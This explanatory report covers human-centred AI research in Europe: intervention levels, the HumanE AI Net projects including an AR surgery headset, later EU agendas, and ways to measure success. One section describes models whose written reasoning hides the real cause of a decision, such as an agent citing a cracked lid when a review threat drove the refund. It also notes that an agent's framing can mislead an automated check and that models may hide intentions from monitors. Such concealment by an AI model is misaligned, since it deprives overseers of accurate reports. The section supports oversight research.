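Limits set in advance will sometimes be wrong for a particular case. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that designers should plan for this and treat the ability to intervene as a separate requirement. An intervention changes an automated process for a limited time or a single case, and then the process resumes. An emergency stop shuts the system down, and a reconfiguration changes it permanently.

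Herrmann gives the example of truck drivers who switch off an automatic brake because it reacts to cars joining the motorway. Some forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended the brake for a short time would remove that risk.

Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they take.

| Level | What the person does | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Puts a decision on hold | Delays a refund until the kettle arrives |
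| 2 | Rejects or changes one decision | Pays 60 euros instead of 80 |
| 3 | Changes data or a rule for one case | Allows 150 euros for one customer |
| 4 | Changes a rule to explore its effects | Tries several limits on one complaint and compares the results |
| 5 | Changes a rule for one type of future case | Pauses toaster refunds until the manufacturer replies |
| 6 | Changes several connected decisions | Holds every refund linked to a suspected fraud |

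The levels come from a theory of how people plan their actions, and nobody has yet tested them. Herrmann knows of no complete system of this kind to study, only single features such as a heating system's party mode.

Intervenability is a separate requirement, but Herrmann calls explainability "indispensable" to it because people have to know where an intervention would help and what it would do. If a self-parking car rolls towards the unprotected roots of a tree, the driver should know whether a camera is dirty or the system cannot recognise such places. This argument is convincing for a driver who wants to adjust the system, but one who stops the car because children are approaching only has to see the children. Likewise, the owner can hold a refund without knowing why the agent proposed it, but she could easily do damage if she changed a rule for a month without knowing how the agent would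 apply it. The need for explanation therefore seems to grow with the level of intervention.

Stepping in also takes time, and a fast agent may act before anyone can. If the shop released payments an hour after the agent approved them, the owner would have time to stop one. Herrmann adds that organisations must support employees who intervene, and should record what those employees changed. If the owner corrects the same kind of refund every week, she should revise the agent's limits.

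### Written reasoning and model internals

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. Anyone who reads the language can follow this text, so the shop's owner is most likely to use it as the explanation. But it may not accurately record how the model reached its decision, a concern raised in several studies that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite.

Researchers can test the fidelity of a model's written reasoning by planting a hint in a question. If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out part of the cause. Models have often failed these tests. The refund agent might write that it paid because the lid was cracked, when it would not have paid without the customer's threat to post a bad review. The owner could check by running the same complaint again without the threat.

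Written reasoning can also mislead whoever reviews it. During development, Anthropic's automated check was worse at spotting actions that went beyond the user's wishes when it also saw the agent's messages and the results of its actions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence on the verdict. People in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies made a similar mistake when they trusted a process that looked reasonable.

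Reasoning that reveals a bad plan is still valuable, because the action itself may look harmless. Trębacz and colleagues recommend monitoring written reasoning as well as actions, because checking actions alone can miss a model that hides its intentions. Alarming reasoning is therefore a good reason for the owner to investigate, though reassuring reasoning is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

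Researchers in interpretability, the study of models' internals, search the numbers that a neural network computes for patterns that correspond to a concept, such as a threat in a customer's message. They can then weaken a pattern and see whether the model still grants the refund. If it doesn't, they have evidence that the pattern influenced the decision, which the model's written account alone cannot provide. They may still mislabel the pattern or overlook others that matter just as much.

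This work requires expertise and access to the model's internal numbers. The provider has that access, and so do outside researchers if the provider publishes the model or gives them access. A shop that rents its agent over the internet usually does not. The shop's owner benefits only if the provider uses the findings to correct the model or to give her information she can act on, such as a warning that threats have been influencing refunds.

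## How have the agendas been put into practice, and how is success measured?

HumanE AI Net, which continued the work of the 2019 plan, had four years and about 12 million euros to turn human-centred AI into something people could use. Its best-documented trial tested a headset that shows surgeons where a patient's blood vessels lie. Much of its other output was papers, datasets and demonstrations. Researchers have still not agreed on how to judge whether a project has made AI more human-centred.

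### What HumanE AI Net produced

The network ran from September 2020 to August 2024 with a budget of 11,996,875 euros, according to INESC TEC, one of its Portuguese partners. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, coordinated it. At the launch, DFKI's *HumanE-AI-Net* (2020) reported 53 partners, including Airbus, SAP, Philips and Thales, and 21 countries. CORDIS's *Making artificial intelligence human-centric* lists 59 participants, some of which left. Split evenly among 53 partners, the budget would have given each about 226,000 euros, or 57,000 a year, perhaps enough to pay for one junior researcher.

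The micro-projects proposed in the 2019 plan, which typically lasted one to four months, suited such small sums. According to CORDIS, in the first 18 months the partners started nearly 70 of them and produced 82 publications, some in leading journals such as *Nature* and *PNAS*. These figures show that the partners collaborated and published, but they don't measure whether anyone outside research benefited.

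#### A headset for pancreatic surgery

Surgeons who remove pancreatic tumours work very close to major blood vessels, whose layout varies from patient to patient. A team from DFKI and a hospital in Saarbrücken built ARAS, a system to help them. The network funded the work, according to DFKI's *Artificial Intelligence in Surgery*.

*Beyond the visible* (Javaheri, Ghamarnejad and colleagues, 2024) describes a headset system for tumour surgery. Before the operation, an expert surgeon uses imaging software to build a 3D model of the tumour and nearby vessels from a recent CT scan. The surgical team views the model through a headset, turns and enlarges it, and rehearses the removal. In the operating theatre, a surgeon fixes a small printed marker to the patient's breastbone. The headset tracks the marker with its camera and lays the model over the patient's body, adjusting it as the patient breathes.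 Once the abdomen is open, the surgeon lines the model up with a large vein that hardly moves, and the headset then holds the model in place.

The first test covered five patients. Four surgeons who took part in the operations filled in a questionnaire for each patient and rated the system 5 out of 5 for planning every time. For one patient, the CT images had suggested that the surgeons could save the spleen. The 3D model showed a winding artery and a tumour close to a vein, so they expected to have to remove the spleen, and the operation confirmed this.

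The system showed the tumour less reliably once surgeons began to free the pancreas from surrounding tissue. In two patients, the organ shifted so much that the displayed tumour no longer matched the real one well, although the main vessels remained easy to identify. In one of these patients, the surgeons also discovered during the operation that the tumour had grown into a major vein, and they had to remove and rebuild part of the vein.

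The team then compared 20 patients treated with the headset with 60 similar patients from the hospital's earlier records. Javaheri, Ghamarnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Perioperative Outcomes of Pancreatic Surgery with Wearable Augmented Reality Assistance System*, report these averages and percentages:

| Outcome | With the headset | Earlier patients |
|---|---|---|
| Operating time | 246 minutes | 299 minutes |
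| Blood transfused during surgery | 0 units | 0.5 units |
| Patients with tumour cells at the edge of the removed tissue | 0% | 20% |
| Hospital stay | 13.8 days | 17.9 days |

All four differences were statistically significant. The headset group included more patients who needed part of an artery removed, so easier cases are unlikely to explain its better results. But the surgeons may have gained experience since the earlier operations, or taken extra care because they were testing a new device. Javaheri and colleagues call the system effective, but a comparison with past patients can't establish that. A trial that randomly assigned patients to surgery with or without the headset would provide much stronger evidence.

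It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from AI. In CORDIS's *Establishing a new era in human-AI collaboration*, Paul Lukowicz, the network's coordinator and a co-author of both papers, describes the operation as a collaboration between AI and the surgeon. In the technical description, however, language models and generative AI let surgeons control the display by voice, while a surgeon builds the anatomical model. The trial is therefore better evidence that the display is useful than that AI and the surgeon collaborated.

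The surgeons did not need an explanation of how the system had placed each vessel, because they checked the display independently of the headset, by feeling for a pulse and using ultrasound. A loan clerk has no comparable way to check a credit score.

#### Projects without a user trial

A micro-project by researchers in Bologna and at the Central European University modelled people and AI systems mathematically. According to AI4Europe's *Agent based modeling of the Human-AI ecosystem*, the researchers paid particular attention to interactions among three parties, such as two people and one AI system. For example, two colleagues might each ignore an assistant's advice when alone but follow it when it settles an argument between them. A model of pairs alone would not capture this. The project analysed the system at rest, left how it changes over time for later work, and led to a paper. The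 project belongs to the societal strand of the 2019 plan, and its results are theoretical.

*HumanE AI Net*, the network's page on the European AI platform AI4Europe, lists an explanation tool called LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations). Pedreschi and Giannotti, who had contributed to the 2019 plan, helped to invent it before the network began. To explain a refused loan, LORE generates many artificial applications similar to the real one, runs the bank's model on them, and trains a small decision tree on the results. The branch that contains the real application becomes the explanation, such as "if debts are above 8,000 euros and time in the job is less than two years, refuse". Nearby branches with the opposite result provide counterfactuals, such as "if debts were below 8,000 euros, approve".

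Developers can measure LORE's fidelity automatically, but they need to test the rule with people to find out whether it helps them. An applicant might fully understand the rule and still be unable to reduce her debts.

Other micro-projects worked on estimating air pollution without expensive roadside sensors, countering disinformation, and helping migrants with official forms through a chatbot. CORDIS calls these practical tools but reports no trials with users. Researchers could test the chatbot fairly simply by asking one group of migrants to complete a form with its help and another to do so without it, then counting the errors and the applications that officials sent back.

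fortiss' *Shaping the digital future with "AI Made in Europe"*, a closing account by a partner in Munich, makes larger claims. It credits the project with demonstrating that AI can enhance human autonomy, and mentions tools that improved doctors' diagnoses, but gives no figures for either. Autonomy is particularly hard to demonstrate, because a tool that gives people more options may also steer them towards one of them.

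### A community in search of a method

With the Dutch Hybrid Intelligence Centre, the network also launched an annual conference on hybrid human-artificial intelligence, meaning systems in which people and AI work together. The first took place in 2022, and the organisers scheduled the fourth for June 2025 in Pisa. Lukowicz expected the series to continue after the grant ended, and argues that scientific communities are usually defined by where they publish and meet. If so, the conference may matter more than any single micro-project.

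The network also trained students. In 2021, 60 people attended a course on human-centred AI in Berlin and another 50 joined online. The organisers made the slides available for universities to reuse.

After 18 months, the network said a core challenge was the lack of a research method that combines AI, human-computer interaction and social science. According to CORDIS, its first contribution to such a method was a set of dedicated datasets.

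Success is hard to measure because each discipline has its own idea of a good test. A machine-learning researcher can run two models on the same 10,000 loan files and compare their errors within minutes. A researcher in human-computer interaction might watch 20 clerks use one of the models for an afternoon. A sociologist might spend six months in the bank and discover that the clerks share tricks for getting around the system. If the bank updates the model every month, the sociologist's study covers six versions of it. But the comparison on 10,000 files includes no clerks, so it can't show how people use either model.

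#### Designing for the moment when things go wrong

In June 2022, researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl to prepare a manifesto on human-centred AI. The organisers, Mackay, Shawe-Taylor and van Harmelen, report that the group chose four pillars: collaboration; control and adaptivity; transparency and explainability; and the effects on society. They say the group also worked on metrics and benchmarks for each pillar, but their report does not set these out.

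The report is more specific about a design exercise the participants tried. Each group chose a user and a situation, wrote a scenario, and sketched the system on paper or in another simple form. The group then filmed a short video of someone using it, including at least one moment when the system broke down.

A team designing a car that shares the driving with its owner could use the same steps. The team might choose a commuter approaching roadworks on a motorway, and draw the dashboard on cardboard. In the film, the car hands back the steering while she is reading a message. She grabs the wheel but wrongly assumes that the car will still brake for her.

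The driver needs to know which tasks are hers. A test of the car's cameras would not have revealed this need, because the cameras may have detected the roadworks perfectly. The designers could add separate signals for steering and braking, film the scene again, and then put drivers who don't know the script in a simulator to see how many brake in time. Filming helps the team find the right question, but they need the simulator for evidence that the new design is safer.

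This exercise also gives explanation a clear purpose. The driver needs a short message that she must brake now, because a long account of why the cameras recognised the roadworks would come too late to help her. An engineer could study that account afterwards.

#### When teams change the arrangement

Companies are often less deliberate in deciding what role people will play. Suksakul and colleagues observed shifting authority in their chatbot study. Such shifts make success harder to measure, because a team may change the human role while it is collecting results.

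Suppose a chatbot passes a question to support staff whenever its confidence is below 80%. Of 1,000 questions, 300 reach the staff, who correct 45 wrong answers. An engineer then lowers the threshold to 60% to save time. Now 100 questions reach the staff, and they correct 20 wrong answers. The other 25 wrong answers go straight to customers, but a manager who sees only the drop in corrections might conclude that the chatbot has improved or that the staff have become careless.

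The team would need to record the threshold, who changed it and who could overrule the chatbot, and check a sample of the answers that no one reviewed. Without this information, readers can learn very little about human oversight from a report that staff corrected 20 answers.

### What later agendas kept

European agendas written since 2019 have kept explainability, usually as one goal among many. The AI, Data and Robotics Association (Adra) represents research and industry in a partnership with the European Commission. Its *Strategic Research, Innovation, and Deployment Agenda 2025-2027* (Heintz, Belbachir and Curry, 2024) lists explainability with safety, robustness, privacy, fairness and energy efficiency among the properties that trustworthy systems should have by design.

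Heintz and colleagues also want general-purpose AI models to be able to explain their outputs without becoming less accurate or much more expensive to run. This is milder than the 2019 plan's rule against adopting unexplained tools for high-stakes decisions. The later agenda keeps more of the 2019 plan's technical programme. It lists shared representations as a near-term research topic, and its editors expect Europe to need hybrids of neural networks and symbolic reasoning for trustworthy, human-centred AI.

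The agenda's tables of objectives say that generative models should explain individual queries in the near term and, in the medium term, offer detailed explanations that adapt to different levels of abstraction. The tables don't specify how faithful those explanations should be or how many users should understand them. The editors do, however, suggest a goal of at least 100 papers a year at each major conference or journal.

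They acknowledge that the field lacks knowledge and good practice in "human oversight at scale", and that auditing methods are not yet validated and accepted. They plan to review existing oversight methods, then develop and test better ones. The EU was already making oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, so organisations may have to comply before researchers can tell them which methods work.

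Heintz and colleagues also observe that researchers have been studying the dimensions of trustworthiness one at a time, and want them to study combinations next. Combinations matter because properties such as explainability and privacy can conflict.

#### Factories, pilots and funding calls

The European Commission's *ERA Industrial Technologies Roadmap on Human-Centric Research and Innovation* (2024) applies the human-centric idea to manufacturing. In the foreword, Commissioner Iliana Ivanova associates the idea with trust, security, openness and inclusiveness, and hopes it will improve workers' engagement, safety, wellbeing and productivity. She emphasises designing technology and workplaces together, and does not include explainability among the values she names.

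The roadmap draws on counts of patents and start-ups, investment figures, and a survey of manufacturers. Ivanova notes that international competitors are ahead of Europe in patenting complex technologies related to human-centricity. Patents are easy to count, but a company can patent a back-support device that no worker wants to wear. The survey came closer to measuring workers' control by asking about their involvement in decisions, design and development. A factory could go further and record how often managers changed a plan because of what workers said.

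Explainability has a more central role in HumAIne, a three-year project under Horizon Europe, the EU's current research programme. According to CORDIS, its developers plan to use explanations to guide people as they give feedback to models. They also want explanations to cover the wider context instead of listing how much each input matters to a single model. This is close to the 2019 vision of people understanding a system and then steering it.

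CORDIS's *Hybrid Human-AI Decision Support for Enhanced Human Empowerment in Dynamic Situations* lists a benchmark suite for explanation methods among the project's outputs. The project has also run pilots, which Voulgarakis (2025) presented in *Human-in-the-Loop AI for Trustworthy Decision Support* at a workshop on human-centric AI in Bucharest. To support the idea behind the project, the pilots would have to compare people who see explanations when they correct a model with people who don't. If both groups improved the model equally, the improvement would be due to their feedback rather than the explanations.

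Researchers in this field apply for far more money than is available. A 2024 Horizon Europe call on explainable and robust AI attracted 131 proposals, according to figures reproduced by Ideal-ist. Evaluators rated 92 of them good enough to fund, with combined requests of 673 million euros, but the programme selected three. The cut-off was the maximum score of 15 points, so good ideas about explainability may go untested because a proposal lost half a point.

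### Six ways to measure success

Researchers and organisations can judge a human-centred system in at least six ways. The table applies them to a bank deciding whether to keep a new explanation screen.

| Measure | How the bank could test it | How far researchers agree on a test |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Check how well the explanations reproduce the model's scores on new applications | Several tests exist, and they can give different results |
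| Comprehensibility | Ask clerks how a score would change if an applicant paid off a loan, then run the model | Researchers usually write their own questions |
| Appropriate reliance | Count how often clerks accept right advice and reject wrong advice | The two rates are common, but there is no standard pass mark |
| Joint performance | Compare clerks alone, the model alone and both together on the same files | The comparison is well established |
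| Harm prevented | Count wrongful refusals with and without the new screen | Medicine has established outcomes and trial designs, but lending has no equivalent standard |
| Sense of control | Ask clerks whether they feel able to change a decision | Questionnaires exist, but none is standard for overseeing AI |

A measure with a precise formula can still leave room for choice. In Selbæk and Hammer's fidelity test, LIME scored much better after rescaling, and a company could truthfully report either score. Joint performance has the clearest method, but few of the generative AI experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected had applied it in full.

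The measures can also conflict. Suppose the bank takes 1,000 past customers who were approved for loans under an older rule but whom its new model would refuse. The model is right about the 800 who failed to repay and wrong about the 200 who repaid in full. One group of clerks sees only the model's score, and a similar group also sees an explanation. Clerks without the model would get 700 cases right.

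| Result | Score only | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between explanation and model | No explanation | 95% |
| Clerks' correct answers about how a change would affect the score | 40% | 90% |
| Right refusals accepted, out of 800 | 720 | 776 |
| Wrong refusals rejected, out of 200 | 80 | 40 |
| Correct decisions, out of 1,000 | 800 | 816 |
| Reliable customers refused | 120 | 160 |
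| Clerks' rating of their own control, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

The explanation is faithful, the clerks understand it, and they feel more in control. They also get 816 decisions right, compared with 800 for the model alone and 700 for the clerks without the model. This would count as a success in most experiments on human-AI teams.

The new screen is worse for reliable customers. The clerks now refuse 160 of them, 40 more than before, because the explanations make the model's mistakes more convincing. The overall figure still rises because the clerks approve only 24 people who won't repay, down from 80. If each bad loan costs the bank 4,000 euros, this saves it 224,000 euros.

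Whether the screen prevents harm therefore depends on whose harm the bank counts. The bank could defend the new screen by pointing out that a loan someone can't repay also hurts the borrower. But it couldn't honestly cite the 816 correct decisions as proof that the system serves applicants better, because a bad loan and a wrongful refusal lower that number equally.

Heintz and colleagues see a need to combine the relevant attributes of trust into a single confidence score. This would make it easier for buyers to compare products, but in this example, good results for fidelity, understanding and control could easily outweigh the extra refusals and hide them from the buyer. A label that reported each result separately would be harder to read but more useful to anyone deciding whether the trade-off was acceptable.

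Trust is a doubtful target. The Adra agenda aims for a measurable rise in users' trust and acceptance, but its editors also warn that too much trust is as dangerous as too little. The clerks with the new screen trust the model more than the others do, and that is the problem for the 40 extra customers. An organisation that measures trust should compare it with how often the system is right, ideally for each kind of case.

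Harm is probably the most important of the six measures and often the hardest to observe. A surgeon learns within days whether a patient needed a transfusion, but a bank never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The bank in the example knows whether its past customers repaid only because it had already lent them money. To keep measuring wrongful refusals after introducing the model, the bank could approve small loans for a random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse and see how many repay, though it would lose money on some of those loans.
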